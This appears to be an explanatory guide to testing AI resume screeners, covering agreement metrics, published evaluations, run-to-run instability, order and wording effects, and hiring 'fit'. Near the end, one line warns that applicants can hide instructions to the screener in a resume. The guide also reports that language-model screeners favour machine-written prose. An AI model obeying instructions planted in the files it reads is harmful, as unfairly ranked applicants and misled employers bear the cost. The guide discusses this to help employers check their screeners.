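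Kappa values from different rounds are no more comparable than F1 values. Baygin and colleagues constructed two tables with the same 85% agreement, but kappa was 0.70 in the balanced table and 0.32 in the one where most cases were positive.

People who judge the same resumes often agree only modestly. Kickresume, a company that sells resume-writing tools, had six recruiters judge the same 100 pairs of resumes and job advertisements. Kappa between two recruiters ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 and averaged 0.49. An AI matching tool agreed with the recruiters almost as much as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.45.

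Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, report less agreement in a larger experiment. They asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' resumes each. The recruiters wanted to interview 62% of the engineers, and two recruiters who saw the same resume agreed 64% of the time. If both say yes to 62%, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.24. The F1 between them is 0.71, lower than the 0.77 that saying yes to every resume would score. These recruiters came from different companies and had no common job description, so two colleagues filling one vacancy may well agree more often.

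*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, treats agreement between people as the upper limit for a machine. It also reports the model's kappa with each person separately, since a pooled figure could hide that the model agrees mainly with one of them. The limit isn't strict, because a model fitted to one recruiter's past choices may learn that recruiter's habits and agree with the recruiter more often than a colleague does. Low agreement between people makes the labels less reliable, so it doesn't count in the model's favor.

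The second recruiter must work without seeing the first one's choices or the screener's scores. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters agreed with a language model on 924 of 927 recorded judgments, or 99.7%. The recruiters saw the system's answer first and only had to confirm or change it. The paper says that this figure does not measure accuracy against blind human judgment.

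## Read the results of tests on real applications

Few published tests compare a language model's choices with people's decisions about the same applicants, and most are small. Their F1 scores range from 0.06 to 0.82. Much of that spread comes from differences in the applicant pool and the base rate.

### Candidates whom recruiters had already chosen

*RecruitBench*, Sood's student project at Stanford, uses the hiring records of startups. Professional recruiters found 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs and submitted them to the hiring teams, which reviewed the applications in two passes before inviting anyone to interview. The label is whether a candidate reached an interview, and 496 (31%) did. Sood kept 470 candidates for the test and used the rest to choose cutoffs and supply examples. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

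Simple methods did about as well as guessing. Two standard formulas for word overlap between a resume and a job description had AUCs of 0.483 and 0.510, and ranking by resume length had 0.467. Keyword rules like those in applicant tracking systems did best, at 0.545. Their F1 was 0.470 because they accepted so many people that they included 90% of the interviewees. Accepting everyone would have given an F1 of 0.475. The rules' precision was 0.318, slightly above the base rate of 0.311.

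GPT-5.2 reached an AUC of 0.620 when it had only a prompt, the resume and the job description. Sood then added examples of similar candidates the company had accepted before, which raised the AUC to 0.630. Asking the model instead to judge as the hiring manager would, based on the transcript of a conversation about what the manager wanted, raised it to 0.660. Both additions together raised it to 0.685. An employer can easily add a transcript like this, provided the conversation takes place before the manager sees any of the test candidates.

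With about 142 interviewees in the test, the 95% interval around the AUC of 0.685 is roughly 0.63 to 0.74, using a standard approximation. The 0.01 gained from past candidates alone could easily be chance, though the full gain of 0.065 probably isn't. Sood calculates AUC across all 18 jobs together, so some of the gain may come from the extra material helping the model predict which jobs interview a larger share of applicants, rather than which candidates are better. Calculating AUC separately for each job would show whether this is the case.

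Sood gives no overall F1 for GPT-5.2, but we can estimate it from the other figures. The best version accepted 53% of the test candidates, or about 249 people. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for interviewees and others, an AUC of 0.685 implies a recall of about 0.71 and an F1 of about 0.52. Accepting everyone in the test set, where the interview rate was 30.2%, would give an F1 of 0.46, so a clear improvement in ranking produces only a small improvement in F1.

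The prompt-only version's F1 on individual jobs ranged from 0 to 0.842. The average job had only 26 candidates in the test, eight of whom were interviewed. The job with the lowest interview rate probably had about three interviewees, and a screener that misses all three scores zero. The 0.842 is also less impressive than it looks, because accepting everyone would score about 0.69 in the job with the highest interview rate. Adding the manager's wishes reduced the standard deviation of F1 across jobs from 0.228 to 0.171.

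The same system did far better, with an AUC of 0.98, on 26 resumes that a language model had written to fit specific cases, such as a perfect match or an applicant who lacked a firm requirement. A supplier that demonstrates its product on invented resumes is showing buyers an easier task than screening real applications.

### A filter that passes almost everyone

A much larger test, by number of applications, comes from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. It selects fellows, not employees, but the steps resemble a hiring round. According to MATS (2026), an unsigned overview dated 10 May, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program. MATS used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and to give each "stream" (a mentor or research group that takes fellows) recommendations on whether to advance its applicants. Language models then graded the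 remaining applications against rubrics, and the highest scorers went on to the streams. Each stream ranked the people it wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

MATS's public pages support only part of this account. *Summer 2026* gives the same number of fellows and describes admissions in several stages. MATS's description of its winter 2027 round lists three stages, ending with mentors ranking applicants, and doesn't mention a language model. The unsigned pages are therefore the only source for the figures on the model's advice.

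One of those pages, MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, covers 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a stream.

| Model's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

If both kinds of "advance" count as a yes, recall is 251/257, or 97.7%, and precision is 251/8,340, or 3.0%. F1 is 0.058, so by that measure the advice is barely better than advancing every pair, which would score 0.055.

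But F1 is a poor measure of a filter that is only meant to remove hopeless cases. Most streams rank at most 5 to 15 people, so any filter that leaves them a wide choice will have low precision. The model marked 803 pairs for rejection, but the streams ranked six of those applicants. Rejecting 803 pairs at random would have lost about 23 ranked applicants. At three minutes per application, using the filter would have saved about 40 hours of reading. That may justify losing six ranked applicants, although it is only 9% of the work. All six were in three of the 46 streams, which suggests that the filter worked badly for a few streams.

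The difference between "strong" and "lean" is more informative. The "strong advance" group made up 23% of pairs but contained 47% of the pairs the streams ranked, and had an F1 of 0.105. Treating the four grades as a scale gives an AUC of about 0.64, close to GPT-5.2's results in *RecruitBench*.

The recall of 97.7% is probably too high. The streams could see the advice when they made their choices, so the advice may have caused some of the agreement. The count also includes only applicants who had passed the earlier steps, and nobody knows how many good people the first screen removed. It covers 1,059 people, which doesn't match the overview's figure of about 600 who reached the final stage.

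### A score that helps to create its own label

In the second step, language models graded applicants' research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and MATS combined the grades into one score. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests this score on the 1,683 applicants to the empirical research track, 147 of whom appeared on at least one stream's list. The AUC was 0.82. Among the 791 who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.72.

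The first figure is inflated because the score helped to decide who reached the streams. No stream could rank an applicant held back at that step, so every low score there counts as a correct prediction, however good the applicant was. Together, the two AUCs imply that ranked applicants outscored those who never reached the streams in about 93% of pairs, and the selection step guaranteed much of that result. The second figure is fairer, though it probably understates how well the score would sort a full applicant pool.

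Some low scorers reached the streams by other routes, which provides a useful check on the score. Of about 55 people from the bottom fifth of scores who reached the streams, three appeared on a list, compared with about 97 of 337 from the top fifth. The score clearly carries some information about what streams want.

The same data show that the meaning of an F1 depends on the pool. Suppose the screener picks the top fifth of scorers. Its F1 is 0.40 both in the full pool and among those who reached the streams, because F1 ignores correct rejections. But advancing everyone gives an F1 of 0.16 in the full pool and 0.31 in the smaller one, so the screener's gain over advancing everyone looks large in the full pool and modest in the smaller one.

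Agreeing with the streams is also different from finding people who do well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts, with samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The page's summary puts the share below 25% in every cohort, which contradicts the 34% and 26% figures.

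Even these shares may be too high. The analysis used about five features in the first cohort and nine in the others, including education, a coding test and reviewers' scores. In samples this small, the same number of columns of random numbers would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. The features did not include the language-model score, because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet.

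The coding test shows the risk of relying on past decisions. According to MATS, test scores predicted admission with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. The weak correlation is partly due to range restriction, since people with low scores rarely became fellows. But a screener that copied past admissions would still have learned to reward high scores.

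### Two small tests with high scores

The highest F1 comes from a system tested by its own builders. In *An Interpretable AI Decision-Support System for Early-Stage Hiring*, Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov ran a GPT-4o-based screener on 64 real applicants for one Python engineer job. They compared its decisions with those of a recruiter with more than five years' experience, who would have advanced 21 applicants. The system advanced 18, including 16 of the recruiter's 21. Its precision was 0.89, its recall 0.76 and its F1 0.82. Advancing everyone would have given an F1 of 0.49.

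A second, junior recruiter with about a year's experience judged the same applicants and matched the senior recruiter on 14 of the 21, for an F1 of 0.74. The system came closer to the senior recruiter, but only by two matches and one fewer false positive. The 95% interval for the system's recall is 0.55 to 0.89, which easily includes the junior recruiter's 0.67.

The system had several advantages over a plain resume screener. It scored a coding assignment and written or video answers, and searched for applicants' public profiles. The senior recruiter would have rejected two-thirds of the pool, and the system had to match only one person's taste for one job. An employer that gives a model only resumes should not expect 0.82.

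Filatova and colleagues conclude that their system outperforms a professional recruiter, but their test can only support that claim for speed. They estimate 1.70 hours of work per suitable candidate with the system and 3.33 with the recruiter, including a half-hour technical interview. The test can't show whether the system chooses better candidates, because it treats the recruiter's decisions as the correct answers. They propose a much better follow-up in which at least five experienced recruiters would judge each applicant without seeing the system's output.

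An older test shows that a result can be useless despite a high F1. *Ethical AI in Recruitment* (Likaj, 2024), a master's thesis from Graz, compared ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with three recruiters and ten hiring managers at AVL, an automotive technology company. The staff and the ten openings were real, but GPT-4 wrote the 102 resumes. The recruiters shortlisted 69 applicants, and the managers chose 39 of those for an interview.

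Against the recruiters' shortlist, Copilot had an F1 of 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.67. Advancing every applicant would have scored 0.81, because the recruiters had shortlisted 68% of them. Against the managers' list, Copilot scored 0.59 and ChatGPT 0.65, while advancing everyone would have scored 0.55.

Copilot picked 73 people and ChatGPT only 38. Mainly for that reason, Copilot had the higher recall (the share of a list that the model found) and ChatGPT the higher precision (the share of the model's picks who were on the list) on both the recruiters' list and the managers' list of people who got an interview. Likaj concludes that Copilot was closer to the recruiters and ChatGPT closer to the managers, but the thesis compares the models by recall on the recruiters' list and by precision on the managers' list.

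### Why models and people disagree

A model can score low because it misread the resumes or because it graded them by a different standard, and the score alone doesn't show which. Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, using 736 real resumes for 20 openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. GPT-4 Turbo and four students graded each resume from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications, and the students' average was the human rating. The study has no F1 because there was no shortlist.

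The correlation between the model's grades and the students' was 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications. Kappa was lower, between 0.02 and 0.23, partly because a 3 from one and a 4 from the other counts as complete disagreement. The students, who had met to settle the standard for each job, agreed with each other far more than with the model, with an average kappa of 0.79. They were not recruiters, but their grades on a sample of 60 resumes were close to those of three industry experts.

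Vaishampayan and colleagues then read the cases in which the grades differed by two points or more. Of the 595 disagreements they classified, 415 came from different grading rules. If a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 for meeting the requirements, while GPT-4 gave a 1. In 35 cases GPT-4 made something up or misread a requirement, for example by treating a job that required a bachelor's degree as open to people who had only finished high school.

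On 198 resumes with large disagreements, a prompt with step-by-step instructions and one worked example raised exact matches on certifications from 34 to 122. Matches rose only from 42 to 57 for skills and from 65 to 68 for work experience. An employer can therefore remove disagreements about grading rules by writing the rules down, but disagreements about how good someone's experience is are harder to reduce.

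Sometimes human choices have no pattern to learn. For *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador. For each of ten vacancies, a recruiter chose between two invented applicants with similar education, experience and age. Teams of 277 AI agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, chose between the same applicants. The researchers then scored every recruiter and agent on how strongly they tended to choose as a typical AI agent would.

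The average recruiter was 1.77 standard deviations below the average agent that had only the basic instructions, and 0.30 above an agent that chose by coin toss. A blend of 89% coin toss and 11% AI best matched the spread of the recruiters. Giving each agent a real recruiter's background to imitate, and only the information that recruiter had opened, narrowed the gap from 1.77 to 0.80.

This doesn't mean that recruiters usually choose at random. The researchers had matched the applicants so closely that often none was better than the others, and ten choices per person give a noisy measurement. But real shortlists also involve close calls. If a recruiter has 20 places and 40 applicants who are about equally good, even an excellent screener will match only about half of the recruiter's choices.

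### What results are typical

Balanced accuracy makes these tests easier to compare, because advancing everyone scores 0.50 at every base rate.

| Test | Base rate | F1 | F1 for advancing everyone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sood, keyword rules | 31% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| MATS, any "advance" | 3% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| MATS, "strong advance" only | 3% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
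| Filatova and colleagues | 33% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Likaj, Copilot, recruiters' list | 68% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Likaj, ChatGPT, recruiters' list | 68% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Likaj, Copilot, managers' list | 38% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Likaj, ChatGPT, managers' list | 38% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Copilot's F1 score of 0.79 is close to Filatova and colleagues' 0.82, but the corresponding balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.86. Employers have no typical F1 score to use as a target.

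AUC follows a more regular pattern. Among candidates who have already passed some selection, language-model screeners reach about 0.62 to 0.69, and the trained model that predicted hiring managers' decisions in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* reached 0.68. In broader pools, where many applicants are easy to reject, trained models have reached 0.77 to 0.83, and the software company Eightfold reports 0.85 for its own product. Suppliers that quote 0.68 and 0.85 may therefore be selling equally good screeners that were tested on different pools.

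The labels also limit how well any screener can score. Sood notes that recruiters' incentives and company politics affect who gets an interview, and neither appears in a resume. An AUC of 0.68 could therefore be due to a mediocre screener or to inconsistent decisions by recruiters. Of the tests that used an employer's decision as the label, only the one with 64 applicants had a second recruiter judge the same people.

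The newest model named in any of these tests is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Newer models may well read resumes better. But if a screener reaches an AUC of 0.9 on candidates a recruiter has already selected, the employer should check the records for leaked outcomes before crediting the product.

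## Check that scores do not move with things that should not matter

A screener can get the same F1 on two runs but pick different people. Suppose the screener that advanced 30 of 200 applicants runs again on the same files. It again advances 30 people, 12 of them interviewees, so its F1 is still 0.48. But nine of the 30 are new, replacing nine people from the first run. Whether those 18 applicants advance depends on which run the employer uses.

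*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found this pattern outside hiring, in a benchmark where one language model judges the answers of others. An unchanged rerun moved the total score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

An employer should therefore count flips as well as calculate F1. A simple measure is turnover, the share of the first run's picks that are missing from the second. Here it is 9/30, or 30%, compared with about 85% for two random draws of 30 applicants. Dividing the 18 flips by all 200 applicants gives 9%, which is misleading for the same reason as accuracy.

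### Repeat the run before changing anything

Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and evaluators often set it to 0, hoping to get the same answer every time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that this is not enough, because two of the services they used added randomness the researchers could not control. Some reasoning models don't let the user change the temperature.

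*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) ran 572 CVs through several screeners seven times. The group that made the cut changed by up to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna, while two other systems, JEV and Laya, were almost or completely stable. Ties explain some of the difference. If a model gives 15 applicants a score of 75 and there are places for only six of them, a tiny change in score decides who gets in. The employer should decide in advance how to break ties. It can also average several runs, which makes ties rarer and reduces noise. If the runs are independent, the average of four scores varies half as much as a single score.

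Commercial products can have the same problem. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. It posted ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each. For a legal officer job, Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of ten identical applications for a technologist job the same 28% match.

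Privacy International then set a rejection threshold of 6 on Talenteria, and two of the identical legal candidates scored below it. The platform also applied the threshold inconsistently, rejecting two technologist candidates with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. Talenteria replied that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring, so the results may not describe the current product. Manatal did not reply.

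Repeated runs also show which applicants need a closer look. After five runs, an employer might find that the screener always picked 20 of the 200 applicants, never picked 160 and sometimes picked the other 20. A recruiter can read the applications from the 20 inconsistent cases in an hour, at three minutes each.

### Change one thing at a time

Once the employer knows how much the picks change between identical runs, it can shuffle the resumes, reword the prompt, ask for a different kind of output and try another model, one at a time. It should compare each result with the identical runs, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends. If 20% of the picks change between identical runs and 22% change after rewording, the new wording has probably had little effect. Tests that change an applicant's name need the same baseline, because *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that 72 to 88% of the cases that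 shifted sharply with the name also shifted sharply when only the random seed changed.

The order of the resumes can have a large effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this with 210 resumes that GPT-5.6 wrote for 14 jobs in India, including jobs in IT, law, medicine and education. Each job had one resume that met exactly the required qualifications, seven that lacked one to three of them, and seven that added one to three preferred qualifications. The correct order was therefore known in advance, and 15 experts agreed with it in about 80% of their judgments.

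When four open-weight models compared two of these resumes, all four chose the stronger one more often if it was shown second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it was shown first, although some of these misses may be ties, which the format allowed. When the models ranked four resumes, the strongest was most likely to be ranked top if it was shown last.

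Vohra and Ravikiran found a small effect in the opposite direction. In their test, five other models ranked four candidates at a time, and those listed first gained 0.11 places on average, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.18. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a fixed rule. The employer has to shuffle the resumes and run the comparison several times, or have the model score each resume separately.

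Rewording the instructions seems to matter less, at least for averages. Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three versions of their prompts, and two rewordings in Vohra and Ravikiran's test did not change the average difference between groups of names. But individual decisions can flip while the average stays the same, so an employer still has to count how many do.

Changing what the prompt tells the model about the job or the company can have a much larger effect. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, asked Claude, GPT, Gemini and three experienced recruiters to score resumes out of 100 for an associate product manager job. In one part of the study, everyone scored ten copies of the same resume. GPT's average was 50.5 when the prompt gave only the job description. It rose to 76.1 when the prompt described the employer as a multinational and to 77.8 when it described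 a startup. Gemini's average rose from 72.8 to 76.7 for the multinational but did not clearly change for the startup, and Claude's did not clearly change for either.

Two results cast doubt on Varshney and Ganuthula's view that GPT's shifts are adaptation to the company. When the study used ten different resumes, the same description of the multinational lowered GPT's average from 64.3 to 58.5. GPT also treated the identical copies differently, since the test statistics imply that the rise from 50.5 to 76.1 had a standard deviation of about 13 points across them.

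The researchers also cut the job description down to the title, a short summary and the core requirements. For the ten different resumes, GPT's average rose from 64.3 to 82.9 and Gemini's from 65.4 to 72.0, while Claude's fell from 66.6 to 65.6. Varshney and Ganuthula report much smaller changes in the recruiters' scores, but there were only three recruiters, and one gave every candidate zero in some conditions.

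If scores rise generally but candidates stay in the same order, an employer that always takes the top 20 will choose the same people. With a fixed cutoff of 70, however, a shorter job advertisement could raise scores enough to let nearly everybody through. Employers that use a fixed cutoff should recheck it whenever the job description changes.

### Pass or fail, grades and scores

Roy and colleagues also compared different kinds of output for single resumes, running each one 20 times. The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which a model's average judgment fell by any amount after the resume lost three required qualifications. The last column gives the score cutoff that best reproduces the model's own pass/fail decisions.

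| Model | Pass/fail | 1–5 | 0–100 | Matching cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% | 73 |

Scores out of 100 changed the most when qualifications were missing, and pass/fail answers changed the least. For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the resume lacked three required qualifications, but the model still passed the resume every time.

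Using a rubric that made the models mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear did not solve the problem. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that uses a rubric should delete a few qualifications from real resumes and check whether the grades change.

The score that corresponds to a pass also varies by model. A score of 65 corresponds to a pass from MiniMax-M3 or Nemotron-3-Ultra and to a rejection from the other two. Even the best cutoff reproduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass/fail answers with a balanced accuracy of only 78%, so an employer can't assume that a model's scores and pass/fail answers are interchangeable. The employer should test the format it will use and set the cutoff on its own applications.

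Even when a scale has few grades, models may use only some of them. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings from nine models, on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The models rated answers to interview questions, not resumes. They gave "Leaning Hire" 77% of the time and "Leaning No Hire" 14%, and never used "No Hire". A standard measure of spread was 2.03, compared with the 5 it would be if the models used all the grades equally.

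The models may not be the only cause of this. The audit used only ten answers, all from a popular public collection of good examples, so a sensible interviewer might also have given most of them similar grades. An employer can easily check a screener for the same problem by counting how often it gives each grade. If 150 of 200 applicants get a 3, the grades can't determine which 30 to advance.

### Swap the model

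Models agree closely with each other when one group of candidates is clearly stronger. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models scored 50 resumes for each of ten jobs. Half of the resumes matched the job closely and half moderately. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged about 0.91.

Models agree less when candidates are closely matched or the standard is open to interpretation. In the nine-model audit, GPT-5.4-pro always rated the sample answer about tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated it "Leaning Hire". The rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro was only 0.25, compared with up to 0.87 between models from different companies. But with ten answers, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.76, so the audit can't establish that models from the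 same company agree less.

The models in that audit also differed in repeatability. On a scale where 1 means that rerunning the model adds no variation, GPT-5.4-pro reached 0.85 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.16. The narrow range of answers probably lowered these figures, because the measure compares noise with the real differences between answers.

A new version of a model can also give lower scores than the old one. In the Japanese test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave lower average scores than GPT-5.1 for content, structure and language. This matters for employers that buy a finished product, because the supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name. Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month. An employer should ask its supplier to announce model changes. It should also keep a fixed set of test applications and run them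 again after each update. It should avoid changing models halfway through a vacancy, or score all the applicants again if it does.

### The same facts in different words

Two applicants with the same qualifications may write very different resumes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each resume. These were the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of layout errors that appear when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts.

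Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each resume separately, then worked out which candidate in each pair scored higher. Changing the presentation changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of these results, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, with 78% of those comparisons right, but 29.6% of its results still changed. Some of the changes did little harm, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design. With keyword matching, only 4 to 5% of results changed, but it did no better than chance at finding the stronger candidate, so stable results don't show that a screener is useful.

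In one of the models Chen and Xiao tested, layout errors caused the most flips, 47%. Newer models may handle presentation better, but the employer can easily check this by submitting the same resume as a PDF and as plain text.

AI-written resumes are a further problem because language models tend to favor text written by language models. The main evidence comes from Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 human-written resumes from before language models were common and had several models write a new summary for each from the rest of the resume. They then showed each model its own summary next to the human one, without the rest of the resume or a job description, and had it choose the stronger.

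The larger models had a self-preference of 67 to 82% after adjustment for measures of writing quality. These figures are gaps between two probabilities, although Pagan and colleagues describe them as the share of the time that models chose their own text. A gap of 82 points means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The models did not consistently favor their own text over other models' text. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Much of the effect therefore looks like a general preference for machine-written prose. In a simulation across 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's model were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries.

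The effect is probably smaller when a model sees the full application. Pagan and colleagues compared cover letters by 11 models. The most favored writing model's advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale when the screener also saw the resume. Even so, with the worst combination of writing models, about two of the 25 strongest candidates ranked below weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters.

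In Privacy International's test, CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones on both platforms, even though one of the ChatGPT CVs had a placeholder instead of a degree. This is weaker evidence of a preference for AI prose, because ChatGPT had based the CVs on the job description and the platforms may have rewarded matching keywords.

Xu, Li and Jiang reduced the preference by telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding votes from two much smaller models cut the gaps to 30 and 23 points. Before adopting such a panel, an employer should check that the weaker models don't also make it worse at recognising good candidates.

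Applicants can also hide instructions to the screener in a resume, so the employer should confirm that the system treats everything in the file as information about the applicant.

A test on old records can miss the preference for AI prose, because applicants wrote most resumes themselves before 2023. The employer can test for it by having a language model rewrite 50 of the old resumes, checking that the facts are unchanged, and counting how many applicants' scores cross the cutoff.

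## Score passion, motivation and fit

Job advertisements list passion, motivation and "fit" as well as skills, and a language model will grade an applicant on any of them if prompted. Grades for the first three are hard to test because a resume contains little evidence of these qualities, recruiters define them differently, and two people who grade the same application often disagree.

Two nurses with identical careers may feel very differently about nursing, and their resumes won't show it. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) reports a simulation in which each applicant had one of six hidden profiles, such as a strong programmer with poor organisation. The researchers paired every resume with all six profiles, so a resume could not reveal the profile. A language model identified the correct profile 16.7% of the time from the resume alone, which is the rate expected from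 guessing, and 76.1% of the time after a 12-question interview. The simulation shows that an interview can supply missing information, but it doesn't measure how much is missing from real resumes.

People who grade these qualities for a living are often unsure of their own judgment. In *I Just Evaluated 200 Applications and I Have No Idea*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2026) describes having to reduce 200 job applications to a shortlist. He admits that he usually goes "on vibes" and judges candidates differently depending on their place in the pile or whether he has a headache.

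Graders can disagree often even with a written rubric. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied a teaching fellowship in Ghana whose trained graders mark essays from 1 to 5 on motivation, values, grit and leadership. When two graders independently marked the same 576 answers, they gave the same grade only 44% of the time, although about 86% of the pairs were within one grade. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.21.

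This disagreement limits how well any screener can match one grader. If two graders' marks have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, even a screener that exactly matched the average mark of a thousand graders would have an expected correlation of only √r with one of them. The fellowship's table of double grades implies an r of about 0.52, so the limit is about 0.72.

### Three meanings of fit

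Recruiters use "fit" to mean at least three things. Fit with the job means the applicant's skills and preferred ways of working suit the tasks, as when someone who likes working alone applies to be a night-time lab technician. Fit with stated values means the applicant would behave as the organisation says its staff should, for example by reporting their own mistakes. Likeness to current staff means having similar hobbies, schooling and manners.

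Employers have good reasons to look for the first two. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012), a study of hiring at elite firms, cites management research which found that a match between a person's work values and the organisation's culture can improve satisfaction, performance and retention. Likeness has a weaker justification, but a resume contains far more evidence of it. A resume lists a candidate's university and hobbies but doesn't show whether they are willing to report a mistake. A screener that learns "fit" from past shortlists will therefore tend to learn likeness.

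Hiring managers can also favor applicants who are like them even when similarity isn't a criterion. A school hiring manager told Education Week (2026) that he used to decide to interview applicants as soon as he saw they had attended his university. He now uses an AI tool that compares redacted resumes with the skills in the job description, and says it has made him more objective. Redaction can hide the university, but it doesn't help if the job description itself asks for someone who "fits in".

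### How elite firms judged fit and drive

Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at top US law firms, investment banks and consulting firms between 2006 and 2008, and spent nine months observing the recruiting department of one firm. The firms required evaluators to assess fit, which in practice usually meant how applicants spent their free time, not how they worked. Many evaluators asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck in an airport with the applicant.

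When Rivera asked the evaluators to rank their criteria for interviews, 60% put fit first. The share was 75% in law firms, 65% in banks and 40% in consulting firms. Consulting interviews included a business problem to solve, which gave evaluators something else to judge. This explains the pattern better than the demands of the job do, since new consultants do the most teamwork and new lawyers the least.

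Fit also mattered before the interview. Rivera showed evaluators invented resumes, including one for "Blake", who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected Blake because of these sports, although his grades met the firm's minimum and he had relevant experience. An HR manager at a more upper-class bank picked him because he would get along with the traders. If both decisions were used as test labels, a screener that gave Blake the same result for both firms would be marked wrong on one of them.

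Evaluators judged motivation by their own histories too. The firms told them to look for "drive", usually shown by leadership outside the classroom, but didn't define it. One evaluator, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes among the invented candidates first and second. He declined to interview the others, who had higher grades from more prestigious universities and relevant work experience. Evaluators often judged "interest" in the firm by whether the candidate's reasons for applying matched their own. A consultant praised one applicant for giving the answers he himself would have given.

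Rivera does not argue that evaluators used fit as a cover for racial or sex discrimination. White men often rejected other white men for lack of fit, and the firm she observed hired women and minority applicants at higher rates than men and white applicants. Her evidence comes from a narrow group of employers that recruited mainly at elite universities, and largely from what evaluators said about their decisions. It is strong evidence that evaluators can use these words to mean almost anything, but weaker evidence of how often this changes who gets a job.

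A later field experiment measured the effect on invitations. For *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty* (2016), Rivera and Tilcsik sent law firms 316 invented applications that varied the applicant's gender and small signs of class. ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing* reports that the upper-class versions listed sailing, polo and classical music, while the lower-class versions listed track and field, pick-up soccer and country music.

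| Applicant | Interview invitations |
|---|---|
| Upper-class man | 13 |
| Upper-class woman | 3 |
| Lower-class man | 1 |
| Lower-class woman | 5 |

If each version went to about the same number of firms, chance probably doesn't explain the upper-class man's lead, but it could easily explain the differences among the other three. In a separate survey experiment and interviews, lawyers saw upper-class applicants of both sexes as better fits. But they also saw the upper-class women as less committed to a demanding career, which cancelled the women's advantage. Class therefore influenced judgments of "fit" and gender influenced judgments of "commitment", though evaluators can use both words without mentioning class or gender.

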